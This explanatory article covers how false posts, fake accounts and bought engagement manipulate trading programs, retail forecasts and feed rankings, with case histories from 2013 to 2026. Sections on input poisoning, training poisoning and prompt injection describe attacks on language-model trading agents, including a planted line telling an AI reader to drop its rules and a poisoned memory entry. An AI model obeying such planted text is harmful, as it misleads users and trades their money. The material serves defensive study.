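# Manipulating automated decisions through false social media signals

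## From a post to an automated decision

People manipulate automated decisions through social media by planting false posts, likes, shares or follows so that software that reads social media acts in their favour. This software trades company shares, estimates how much inventory a shop will need, or chooses which posts a user sees first. Often no person checks the result before it takes effect.

Such software is usually a decision pipeline, a chain of programs that collects data, scores it and acts on the result, for instance by placing an order or ranking a post. The programs mostly pass along signals, which are numbers or labels derived from posts or user behaviour, such as average sentiment or number of shares. A manipulator can therefore trigger a decision by pushing a number past a threshold, without having to convince anybody.

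### The stages of a pipeline

Take an invented case. A shopper posts that three stores in one city have sold out of Robin, a toy from a stock-market company called Halden Toys, and adds a photograph of an empty shelf. (The company, the toy and the figures about them are made up.)

A trading program first has to obtain the post. Platforms sell direct feeds through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. X and Reddit license their data to business customers, according to Axios' *Truth Social to license its data to Wall Street* (2026). Firms without a licence scrape, using software that repeatedly copies the public web pages.

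Filters then remove most of the material, including duplicates, advertising and posts from accounts that look like bots (run by software). Some pipelines keep only a fixed number of headlines per company per day. Filters seldom check whether a post is true. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of attacks on automated traders, describes the text that reaches these systems as typically scraped or summarised, with no prior check for accuracy.

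Next, the pipeline must link the post to something it can trade. "Robin" could mean a toy, a bird or a first name, and the shopper never mentioned Halden. Software makes this link with a language model or a dictionary of product names and tickers, the short symbols under which shares trade. A mistake here links even a true post to the wrong company.

Scoring turns the text into a number, the sentiment score, which measures how favourable the text is to a company or product. Here it runs from -1 to +1, and the shopper's post might get +0.8. But a favourable tone does not show whether a price should rise or fall. On 4 March 2026 President Trump praised Venezuela's leader on Truth Social, the platform of his company Trump Media, and wrote that oil was beginning to flow. More supply should make oil cheaper, but Graham, Chorazy and Harrington (2026), in *The market moves before Trump posts*, charted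 the following hour and found that a fund tracking the oil price rose sharply about five minutes after the post. One chart cannot prove that the post caused the rise, but it is a reason to learn the direction from past prices rather than infer it from tone.

A single opinion is mostly noise, so the program averages many. Suppose that 40 other posts in the past hour named Halden, with a mean score of +0.05, and that the program buys when the mean passes +0.3. The shopper's post raises the unweighted average only to about +0.07, so the program doesn't buy. But a designer may give widely shared posts more weight. If the 40 posts had five shares each and the shopper's has 300, the average weighted by shares is +0.50, and the program buys. Sixty accounts posting equally positive news would also bring the unweighted average to +0.50.

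Acting means choosing a size and a price as well as a direction. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model reads information and takes actions such as trades, can fold most of the earlier stages into this one. Wang and Saxena write theirs as a function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here m is the day's market data and x is all the text in the agent's feed. The last two outputs are the prices at which the agent would close the position to take a gain or limit a loss. Their version takes about 130 lines of code and one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It contains no average or threshold that an engineer could inspect, and any weight the shopper's post carries is set inside the model.

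In the last stage, learning, the firm uses price movements after the trade to adjust the model or the threshold. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes trading agents as a loop because the agent records outcomes, and those records shape its next decision.

### The same post in a shop and in a feed

A retailer that stocks Robin might run the post through its own pipeline. Linking matches the post to a product code and a region instead of a ticker. Scoring may ignore tone, since an angry post about empty shelves is as good a sign of demand as a happy one. Suppose that in past data, sales rose 10% in the week after weekly mentions doubled. If mentions of Robin climb from 500 to 2,000, they have doubled twice, so the forecast rises from 1,000 toys to 1,210. The software then orders the extra 210 from the supplier. This takes days, whereas the trade took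 a moment, and the retailer learns whether the forecast was right only as the toys sell or stay on the shelf.

On the platform itself the post competes for a place in other people's feeds. Here the pipeline links posts to users. In one common design, a model estimates for each user the chance of each kind of engagement, which covers what users do with a post: views, likes, shares, replies, follows, blocks and reports. The system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up:

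score = a × P(like) + b × P(reply) + c × P(share) − d × P(report)

The highest scores go to the top of the feed. Reactions come back within minutes and alter the estimates for the next user.

The ranking system influences the other two pipelines because it determines how many people see the shopper's post and can share or repeat it. Someone who buys a few hundred early likes may change what a trading program reads without interacting with it directly.

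### Feeds and agents already at work

Trading on posts is an established business. *Trump Media to Sell Wall Street Early Access* (Patton, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 Trump Media announced Truth API, a paid feed of posts in machine-readable form, due to start on 1 August. It opened with the platform's ten top accounts, including those of the president, the White House and the director of the FBI. The company told investors in August that it had signed more than ten customers, mainly trading firms, at $60,000 to $100,000 a month. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Bloomberg, two trading firms agree to pay Trump's Truth Social*, could not confirm that count, but people with direct knowledge told them that the customers included the news and data provider Bloomberg and two high-frequency trading firms, Jump Trading and Susquehanna International Group. All three declined to comment.

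Trump Media officials put the customers' advantage at 50 milliseconds. That is ample time for the software Sen and Lee describe, which can read a text, analyse it and execute a trade in thousandths of a second. The company's interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn, told Axios that even before the feed launched, firms had been scraping Truth Social for months, often against its terms of service, and repackaging the data for institutions. The data was worth collecting because Trump's announcements can move markets. Axios' *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall* (2026) reports that a threat of new tariffs on China in October 2025 sent the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, down 2.7%. Oil futures sank in April 2026 after Trump announced a ceasefire in the Iran war on Truth Social.

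Most of the objections concern fairness. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that subscribers could trade against small investors' standing orders before those investors had a chance to react. They recalled that Thomson Reuters used to release a consumer survey to premium customers two seconds early, and stopped in 2013 after New York's attorney general intervened. The Intercept, a news site, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued Trump and White House officials in August 2026, arguing that the public has a constitutional right to equal access to official statements. The Intercept's own report, *Court Orders Trump Media to Hand Over Truth Social Records* (Washington, 2026), says that on 24 November a federal judge let them request limited records from Trump Media. San Francisco has sued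 separately. Trump Media says in its defence that the posts are public and that customers receive them only "fractionally faster", according to Novaknown's *Trump's Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts* (2026).

In their letter, the Democrats also asked the SEC whether it had analysed how a compromised, spoofed or erroneous post would affect automated trading systems, and whether the feed's authentication was adequate. Even good authentication can establish only which account a post came from, not who was using it.

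On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let private investors connect their own language-model agents to a separate type of account, at first only for trading shares (Robinhood, 2026). The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets them use another service's tools. One sample request in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* asks the agent to look at news, social sentiment and recent prices and build a case for and against a share. The same guide warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in September the company offered agents inside its app to millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers approve each trade by these agents unless they switch approvals off, and Robinhood's *Put institutional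 power to work* lists continuous trading as "coming soon".

Other brokers have set different limits on agents. IG Australia kept its ChatGPT connection read-only, while Interactive Brokers at first let agents draft orders but required the client to submit them, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. A few months later, on 21 October, Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced Autonomous Trading, which needs no approval of individual orders. To qualify, a customer must first make ten trades of at least $100 each over two weeks with manual approval, as Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* explains. The agent can then spend only the cash in its own partition of the account, and it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. These rules cap the loss from a bad decision but do not control what the agent reads before it decides.

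The crypto exchange Coinbase and the German broker Scalable Capital have also opened their platforms to outside AI assistants. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The brokers' guides include no figure for how many customers let an agent trade on social sentiment unattended.

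### Input poisoning, training poisoning and prompt injection

Input poisoning means planting false content for a trained model to read when it makes a decision. Wang and Saxena, who call it information injection, give the example of a fabricated report that a chief executive has been arrested. An agent instructed to treat news as evidence sells the stock without breaking any of its rules. The attacker needs no access to the system beyond the ability to post. If a pipeline weights posts by how often users share them, an attacker can also buy reposts to influence its decisions.

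Training poisoning means planting false content in the data a model learns from. Suppose someone spends months filling toy forums with posts that pair Halden's name with praise. If a vendor later trains a sentiment model on those forums, the model may score any sentence about Halden too high, even one from a sober news report. The damage appears late and persists until somebody retrains or replaces the model. Social media also supplies training data. McGurn told Axios in July 2026 that Trump Media was discussing licences for AI companies to train language models on Truth Social posts.

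In prompt injection, the planted text tries to give a language model new instructions rather than false evidence. For example, a post about Robin might contain an invisible line telling any AI reader to drop its rules and recommend Halden's shares. A program that only counts favourable words cannot follow instructions, so this attack works only when a language model reads the posts. Most security research on language models has dealt with attacks on their instructions, but in Wang and Saxena's tests, fabricated news changed far more trades than planted instructions did.

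The line between input poisoning and training-data poisoning is less clear when a system keeps notes on what it has read. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional trade in which an altered headline, reporting an analyst's upgrade of the chip maker Nvidia, enters an agent's feed on day 1. The agent records in its memory that the outlook is positive. Purchases of 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5 follow, and nobody starts a review until a loss on day 9. This is still input poisoning because nobody retrained the model, but removing the headline from the feed on day 2 would not have removed the memory entry. Feed ranking can blur the line further. If a platform retrains its model every night on the day's engagement, fake likes that lift a post in the afternoon become training data that night.

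### What attackers control and what they know

Wang and Saxena deliberately assume a weak attacker, who has one public account on a platform such as X. The attacker has no capital, no broker, no access to the agent's code, and no knowledge of its model or instructions. One account can be enough against an agent that reads items one at a time. A single account fails against the averaging program in the Halden case unless the post spreads, so an attacker with more resources will run or rent many accounts, using bots or paid people. A duplicate filter would remove sixty identical posts but would probably miss sixty that a language model had worded differently.

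An attacker who hijacks a trusted account does not need other accounts to back up a false post. Truth API's selling point is that one post from one account can be worth a trade, and a hijacker's posts would carry the same weight. House Democrats compared this risk to a 2013 incident in which hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account and share prices briefly plunged. Wang and Saxena exclude account takeovers from their experiments and treat their results as a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve.

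Apart from which accounts they control, attackers differ in how much they know about the target system. In the black-box setting that Wang and Saxena adopt, the attacker cannot see inside the system. In a white-box setting, the attacker has a copy of the model and can try wordings on it until one works. Retail agents fall between these two settings. A customer's instructions are private, but Robinhood's in-app agents run on models from two companies, and its public guide prints sample requests, so an attacker could build a fair imitation and test wordings on it. Wang and Saxena also point out that thousands of agents reading the same feed under near-identical instructions may make the same trade at the same moment, which would multiply the effect of an attack.

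### Lies, mistakes and crazes

Sixty cheerful posts about Robin could have several causes. A shareholder who wanted to sell at a better price may have written all of them. A delivery lorry may have broken down and left the shelves empty, and shoppers may have drawn the wrong conclusion in good faith. Or perhaps children love the toy and parents are queuing for it, but nobody will want one by February. In each case, the pipeline would register much the same burst of mentions, high sentiment scores and rising engagement.

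A bot filter might catch the shareholder, if he used bots. It should let the mistaken shoppers through, because they are genuine users whose posts the pipeline is meant to collect. In the craze, every post is sincere, so there is nothing false to filter. The retailer who ordered extra toys in November read demand correctly but was wrong to expect it to last. These cases can also mix, because once sincere people begin to repeat a planted claim, most of the accounts behind the signal may be real.

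A losing trade or a warehouse of unsold toys is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and any count of incidents based on bad outcomes will include mistakes and crazes. Wang and Saxena argue that a defender also cannot distinguish a fabricated report of an arrest from a genuine breaking report of the same form by content alone, and must check the agent's own market state or the content's provenance, meaning verifiable information about who issued it.

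Investigators can also look for signs of manipulation in trading records. Graham and colleagues examined Trump's posts over 73 days in early 2026 and found 15 events with unusual trading around a post. In several of them, the price moved sharply in the minutes before the post appeared. These posts came from the president's own account, so some of the early traders may have known about them in advance. Someone who plants a false post for profit has the same reason to trade before it appears, and investigators can search for those trades whatever the post says.

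## False posts that moved markets

Several times since 2013, share, oil or bitcoin prices have jumped within minutes of a false post, and news reports have often blamed trading programs. The evidence that programs were responsible is usually thin. Public trading records show the time, price and size of each trade, but not who made it or what the trader had read. Investigators have to infer the rest, mostly from timing, because software can react almost at once, while a person needs at least a few seconds to read a headline and place an order.

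### The Associated Press account, April 2013

The hijacking that House Democrats mentioned to the SEC took place on 23 April 2013. At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, the Associated Press's Twitter account reported that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama had been injured. A hacker group called the Syrian Electronic Army later claimed responsibility. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, date the first definite corrections to 1:10:02, when an Associated Press writer posted that hackers had taken over the account, and 1:10:06, when a correspondent inside the White House said much the same.

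Share prices fell for about two minutes after the tweet and recovered once the corrections appeared. The S&P 500 fell from about 1,578 at 1:07 to 1,563.03 by 1:10, according to *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). The index recovered within three minutes and ended the day up 1%. Exxon Mobil, Apple and Microsoft each lost about 1% in two minutes before rebounding, and share indexes in Canada and Brazil also dipped.

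The famous figure of $136 billion is the index's percentage fall multiplied by the total value of its companies. International Business Times gives the fall as 0.93% and the value as about $14.6 trillion, for a result of $136.5 billion. This measures the change in the paper value of every share in the index, though nobody traded the great majority of them in those minutes. The actual losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and whoever bought from them gained.

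Traders blamed computers the same afternoon, though they were guessing from the price falls they had watched on their screens. One told Wang and colleagues that no human had believed the story. Another, Jonathan Corpina, had called a client two blocks from the White House, who was looking at the building and saw nothing unusual. Corpina thought programs reading headlines might have started the selling and that others had then joined in.

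StreamBase, a supplier to fast trading firms, had let clients feed tweets into their programs since 2009, and a Harvard professor estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of high-frequency firms were considering whether to use news in their algorithms (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). Gandel nevertheless doubts that computers began the fall. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, a market research firm, found that the first high-frequency firms reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet, which is very slow for a program built to trade on news. He concluded that people probably made the first trades and that algorithms trained to follow the market then joined in.

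The fifteen-second delay does not show whether a person or a program reacted, because a program might wait until a story has spread or a second source repeats it. Some services also operated between Twitter and the trading firms. Dataminr, a company that searches social networks and sends alerts to clients, played a part in both the crash and the recovery, according to BuzzFeed News' *How Your Tweets Could Crash The Global Economy*. An alert can go to a person or a program, and the delay would look similar in the trading data. The Wall Street Journal (2013) raised the possibility that even small trading shops could now set off such a market move, which would make the first seller harder to find.

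Baldauf and Mollner had better data than the journalists because the Toronto Stock Exchange gave them a record of every trade that day, usually with the names of the member firms on each side. They studied market makers, traders who leave standing offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. When bad news arrives, the market makers' offers to buy are too high, and other traders hurry to sell to them. A fast market maker can cancel its offers in time, so the slower ones end up buying.

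Baldauf and Mollner measured speed by which firms were first in the queue when a price moved to a new level on the morning before the tweet. Two of the 90 firms fell into the fastest group, and they accounted for 38.1% of trading through standing offers. In the half-minute around the tweet, a faster firm traded 11.55 fewer lots (100 shares each for most stocks) per second through its standing offers than a slower firm, after adjusting for their usual trading. From then until 1:10 p.m., the faster firm traded 46.29 more lots per second. Baldauf and Mollner put the combined advantage at 0.79 Canadian dollars per second.

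That advantage is partly theoretical. The study values every position at 1:10 p.m., just before the corrections, because it uses the hoax as a stand-in for real news. A slow market maker who had to buy while prices fell and kept the shares for another three minutes would have profited.

The Toronto data are good evidence that fast firms protected themselves by withdrawing offers, and fewer offers to buy make a price fall further for the same amount of selling. Similarly, bond futures traders told The Fiscal Times (*How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*) that the gap between buying and selling prices widened sharply. But a program that cancels its offers may be responding to falling prices elsewhere, without any access to Twitter. Stop-loss orders, which some traders blamed for deepening the fall, don't need access to Twitter either, because they are standing instructions to sell once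 a price drops to a set level. Each Toronto firm also traded for many clients, so the records cannot show whose software, if anyone's, had read the post.

Of the 2,367 securities in the sample, 489 fell, 219 rose and 1,405 did not change (the rest had no usable price). Banks tended to fall and mining companies to rise, as one might expect if investors were looking for safety after an attack. This pattern suggests that traders were not selling blindly. A person could have chosen which shares to buy and sell, but so could a program that had learned which shares usually move in opposite directions.

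The best-known academic study of the crash, Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford's *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (2015), is cautious about its cause. The two media theorists distinguish the programs that mine Twitter for information from the programs that place trades, and argue that the links between them are volatile. They worked from commentaries on the crash, and say that its speed and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. In *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms* (2015), written for a wider audience, Karppi compares the crash with a case from April 2015, when the analytics firm Selerity tweeted Twitter's own earnings before their official release and Twitter's shares plunged six seconds later. Selerity's information was correct, and a program built to trade on company earnings would have been able to act on it, whereas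 few firms are likely to have written a rule for explosions at the White House.

### Eli Lilly and free insulin, November 2022

On 10 November 2022, shortly after Twitter began selling blue verification ticks, somebody bought one for an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The company apologised from its real account that afternoon. Lilly's shares closed more than 4% lower the next day, and many people have since cited the episode as proof that an $8 tick can wipe billions of dollars off a company's market value.

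The timing suggests that the fake post did not cause the drop. The post appeared on a Thursday afternoon, while the stock market was open, but the company's shares fell on Friday, after it had disowned the post. A program that treated the announcement as real would have sold on Thursday, and a person who checked the news overnight would have had no reason to sell because of it. Other health-care shares also fell on Friday, while the wider market rose. An encouraging inflation report had come out on Thursday morning, and investors were moving from companies they hold for safety into riskier ones.

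The hoax drew attention to the high price of insulin in the United States, and some investors may have worried about political pressure on the company. That effect would be slower and more ordinary than the one usually claimed. The 4% fall cannot be used to measure the post's effect without accounting for the fall in the rest of the sector.

### The Pentagon picture, May 2023

The false report of 22 May 2023 included an apparently AI-made picture of black smoke beside a building that the posts described as the Pentagon. Twitter accounts with paid blue ticks spread it, including one that used Bloomberg's name but had no connection to the company. The Russian state broadcaster RT and an Indian television channel repeated the claim.

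The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. and had recovered by 10:13. The S&P 500 went from barely up on the day to down 0.15%, then turned positive again at about 10:11. Some reports put its fall nearer 0.3%, probably because they measured from a different starting point. At 10:27, the fire department in Arlington County, where the Pentagon is, posted that there had been no explosion.

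Prices had therefore recovered about 15 minutes before the fire department's statement. Reporters and residents near the building could see that nothing had happened, and a trader could ask them, as Corpina had done ten years earlier. Observers also noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers in front of it.

A move this small is hard to distinguish from the index's usual fluctuations. The timing makes a connection likely but does not show whether software took part. A trading program that scores text would not have analyzed the image, but it could have reacted to the captions or to a news company's name on the account. A person could have reacted to the same things.

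### The SEC's account, January 2024

At 4:11 p.m. on 9 January 2024, hijackers used the SEC's account on X (formerly Twitter) to announce falsely that the agency had approved funds that hold bitcoin directly and trade on stock exchanges. Investors already expected the approval, and the SEC was due to decide by 10 January. The SEC later said that someone had taken control of the telephone number linked to the account, which let them reset the password. A US court has since sentenced one of the men involved.

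Several news organisations repeated the announcement, as they would any decision announced from that account. Bitcoin, which had been trading at around $47,000, rose by more than $1,000. At 4:26 p.m. the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, wrote from a separate account that the post was unauthorised, and at 4:42 the agency posted a correction from the original account. Bitcoin then fell by more than $2,000. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

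In this case, the correction moved the price about twice as far as the false post. One explanation is that many traders had already bought in expectation of approval, so the false news had little further effect, while the denial made them wonder whether approval would come at all. If so, a program that estimated the effect of such a post from its tone alone would have misjudged the size of both price moves.

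People had plenty of time to trade in the fifteen minutes before Gensler's post. Bitcoin trades at all hours on many exchanges, and no published analysis has matched the first purchases to particular firms or programs. The account was also the proper source for the news, so a careful trader who checked it would have found the false announcement there.

### The tariff headline, April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on most of the United States' trading partners. A false headline began to circulate on Monday 7 April, after days of falling share prices. According to the headline, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had said that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had not said this. When asked about a pause on Fox News that morning, he answered that the president would decide what the president would decide.

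Most of the times below come from Czopek's *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (2025) and NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). The time of CNBC's broadcast comes from Poynter, and a newspaper report on the digital newsstand Magzter gives the time by which the gain had disappeared.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Hassett gives his answer on Fox News |
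| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 to 1,100 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts it |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | The business channel CNBC repeats the claim on air; Reuters then publishes it, citing CNBC |
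| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the story fake news |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost everything it gained after 10:08 |

A large account, television and a news agency repeated the headline after a small account posted it, but it is doubtful that the small account took it directly from the interview. Prices began to rise two minutes before the earliest known post on X. Hammer Capital later said that it had only repeated what the market was reacting to, after trading desks began sending the headline round at 10:09. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account also recalled first seeing it at 10:09. If both are right, the headline moved through private channels first, and the small account that took much of the blame was only passing it on.

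Czopek reports that the people behind the Walter Bloomberg account posted the rumour after they found a similar post from 10:12 and, "given the market movement", decided that it must be credible. CNBC's presenters also picked up the story while trying to explain on air why shares were soaring. The rise in prices was not independent evidence for the rumour, because the rumour had probably caused it. A trading program that used a rising price to check a post would make the same mistake.

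Nobody has shown that anyone meant to deceive. NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) notes that several accounts posted identical messages, but such accounts routinely copy headlines from one another, so identical wording is weak evidence of a plan. Somebody may have misheard Hassett, or shortened the interviewer's question and Hassett's reply into a statement. Two days after the posts, Trump did announce a 90-day delay for some tariffs, excluding those on China.

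Reports put the swing at anywhere from $2.4 trillion to $6 trillion, mainly because they measure different things. Dow Jones Market Data calculated that the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about half an hour, which matches the climb from the morning's low, 4.7% below Friday's close, to the peak, 3.4% above it. Fidelity's *Wall St resumes slide after White House denies report of tariff pause* (2025) reports that a 10.5% fall over the previous two sessions had erased nearly $5 trillion, so the index was worth roughly $43 trillion going into Monday. The ten-minute gain was therefore a little under 6%, which means about a third of the 8% climb came before the rumour.

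The $6 trillion figure comes from the financial newsletter The Kobeissi Letter, as quoted by California Insider. It would be about 14% of the index's value, far more than any single move that morning, so it presumably adds the rise and the fall together. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, reports a rise of over 7% and puts the White House denial an hour after the first tweet, whereas Czopek's times put it at about 20 minutes. The S&P 500 closed down 0.2%, after several more swings that had other causes.

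California Insider also writes that algorithmic software sent stocks soaring, but offers no trading data to support this. The report on Magzter is more careful, citing strategies that react to headlines in seconds as one reason misinformation can move prices. Such programs may well have bought at 10:09, but the rise continued for about ten minutes, during the cheering on the trading floor and the discussion on CNBC. A program needs far less time to read one line of text, so people were clearly reacting too, and after several days of heavy losses many of them badly wanted the news to be true.

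### A minister's mistake and some forged screenshots, 2025 and 2026

The largest price move after a false post in 2026 began with a government account that had not been hijacked. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for nearly a fifth of the world's oil, had almost stopped. On 10 March the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, incorrectly announced that the navy had escorted a tanker through the strait. The post disappeared within minutes, and the Department of Energy told the news agency AFP that staff had put the wrong caption on a video, according to its *White House says US Navy has not escorted tanker through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes 'Full Ownership' for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) reports that Wright took "full ownership" two days later and promised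 to review the department's posts personally.

US crude oil fell by as much as 19% that day (Roytburg, *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, 2026). At 1:40 p.m. it stood at about $81 a barrel, 14% below Monday's settlement price (Argus Media, *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower*, 2026). It settled at $83.45, down 11.9% (InvestmentNews, *Oil rollercoaster as a proclamation and a deleted message fuel volatility*, 2026). None of these percentages measures the effect of Wright's post, because prices had been falling since Trump said on Monday that the war was "very complete". Bloomberg reported that oil "extended declines" after the post (*US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post*, 2026).

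Roytburg's other figure comes closer because it covers only ten minutes, in which a fund that holds oil futures lost $84 million of its market value. This is the change in the value of one fund, although the article's headline presents it as the cost to oil markets.

AFP wrote that oil regained some of its losses after the post was deleted, but NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported two days later that futures had struggled to rebound. In 2013 the false tweet had been the only reason to sell, so the old price returned once that reason was gone. Traders in March 2026 also had true reasons to sell, and the published prices don't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. None of these reports identified the sellers. They may have included software, which could have reacted to the post instantly, but human oil traders were also watching for any sign that the strait might reopen.

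The president's own posts give a rough idea of what a successful forgery might do. Davis and Geman (2026), in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"*, collected 269 Truth Social posts from 28 February to 19 August that mentioned Iran or the strait. Brent crude, the international benchmark, moved up or down by an average of 0.73% in the five minutes after a post, compared with 0.2% between ordinary five-minute periods. For posts made while the market was closed, they compared the last prices before the close with the first after the next opening. Those changes also reflect any other news from the night or weekend, so 0.73% probably overstates the effect of the posts alone.

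The effect also shrank over the summer. An oil analyst told Davis and Geman that traders had overreacted in the first weeks, when they had little other information, and had since learned that many of the posts were unrelated to how much oil was leaving the strait. A forged post would have had less effect in August than in March, even if every reader had believed Trump wrote it.

A single post could still move markets sharply when the war was at its most uncertain. Reuters examined a genuine announcement that Trump posted in 2026. In one minute after the post, more than 13,000 oil futures contracts, equal to 13 million barrels, changed hands. Brent fell to about $99, from $112 before an unexplained burst of selling that preceded the post. Trading that fast suggests automation, but Reuters could not establish who had made even the early trades.

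Forged screenshots of Trump's posts have been common, with no sign of similar results. On 6 March 2025, during trading hours in New York, an X account shared an invented post in which Trump threatened foreign investors with capital controls, according to the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2025). Another forgery, from 6 April 2026, had Trump threatening to destroy a whole nation. Duke (2026), in *President Trump Did NOT Post 'Tuesday I Will Be Vaporizing...'*, traced it to an account that appeared to be satirical. Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post A Truth Social Message That Included 'LEAVE THE REFINERIES ALONE'* (2026) covers a third, about Ukrainian attacks on oil refineries, which appeared on 10 October 2026. The fact-checks mention no effect on prices. The October forgery could hardly have had an immediate effect because it appeared on a Saturday, when the main oil and share markets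 were closed.

A screenshot is also a poor way to reach a trading program. Software connected to Trump's real account would never receive it. Software that collects posts from X would receive a picture, and unless it could read text in images, it could score only the words typed above the picture. In the capital-controls case, the only word was "WOW!". Most people who saw the screenshot could read it, and could have checked Trump's account for the post.

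## What fake campaigns cost, earn and risk

A hijacked or official account can move a market with one post, but few people ever control such an account. Someone who wants to push up a small company's shares more often has to make it look as if many people have independently come to like the company. Fake accounts and likes cost very little, but the trade needed to profit from them takes far more capital and leaves records.

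### Buying accounts and engagement

Platforms usually text a code to a new user's phone before opening an account. Vendors get round this check with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards and receive the codes in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of one such code for more than 500 sites. Over the year to July 2025, the price averaged $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo identification rules apply, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

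Finished accounts are also for sale. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) compares their prices in three markets. It was written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga.

| Platform | One text-message code, world average, year to July 2025 | One finished account, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 |
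| X | $0.10 | €0.013 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 |
| Facebook | $0.08 (listed as Meta) | €0.086 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | not priced |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | not priced |

A finished account on X costs less than the average verification code needed to open one. The Cambridge average includes expensive countries such as Japan, whereas people who make accounts to sell can buy codes wherever they are cheapest. Failed codes can also make an account cost more than the price of a single code. In the Cambridge tests on US Facebook accounts, 21% of verification attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another, so a buyer at the first vendor would need nearly five codes for each account.

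Even so, the sixty accounts that lifted the average sentiment score of Halden Toys, the invented company, would cost 78 euro cents on X. Engagement is also cheap there, where €10 buys 156,000 fake views. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ordered engagement for 126 of their own posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The researchers report a total cost of €252, but they give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

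Platforms removed half of these accounts within five weeks, up from 13% in the previous year's test. X removed 82% and TikTok 4%. Removal matters to someone building a following, but a share promoter may need the accounts for only a day or two. Slow delivery is probably a bigger problem for the promoter, because comments that arrive after a planned trade are useless. Vendors delivered about 76% of the fake engagement within 72 hours, compared with 96% a year earlier.

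### A worthless share beside a famous one

Fake accounts still need an audience for their posts. On Twitter, users mark a company with a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by its ticker, and both people and programs search for these tags. A post that tags both Apple and an unknown company appears in searches for Apple. In *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018), Cresci, Lillo and colleagues found groups of bots that seemed to be using this trick on a large scale.

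Researchers collected about nine million tweets from May to September 2017, starting from a list of 6,689 shares. They counted the tweets about each share every hour and found 1,926 peaks, which were hours when the count exceeded that share's mean by more than ten standard deviations. On average, 60% of the tweets in a peak were retweets, compared with 23% in the whole collection. Suspicious tweets tended to name a few large companies next to many tiny ones.

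Real news about an industry could produce such a burst, so Cresci and colleagues checked whether the companies named together were in the same line of business. These companies were less closely related than those that appeared together in the collection as a whole. The peak tweets also mixed large and small companies more than random selection would. Many of the small ones traded over the counter, where entry requirements are much looser than on the main exchanges. A bot detector classed 71% of the suspicious accounts (18,509) as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% of them within a few months.

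The detector could be wrong, and the researchers inferred the motive from the pattern. But the pattern would be a problem for a pipeline even if nobody meant harm. A program that weights tweets by retweets would count each peak as a surge of interest. Some published methods treat companies mentioned together as related, and a program that did this would link an unknown company to Apple.

The same paper repeats a popular story about Cynk Technology, an obscure company whose market value briefly reached $6 billion in 2014, supposedly because trading algorithms detected a fake discussion and bought its shares. The story needs better support, because the paper's source for it is a news article and the paper also misidentifies the owner of the hijacked Associated Press account.

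### Paid writers and private groups

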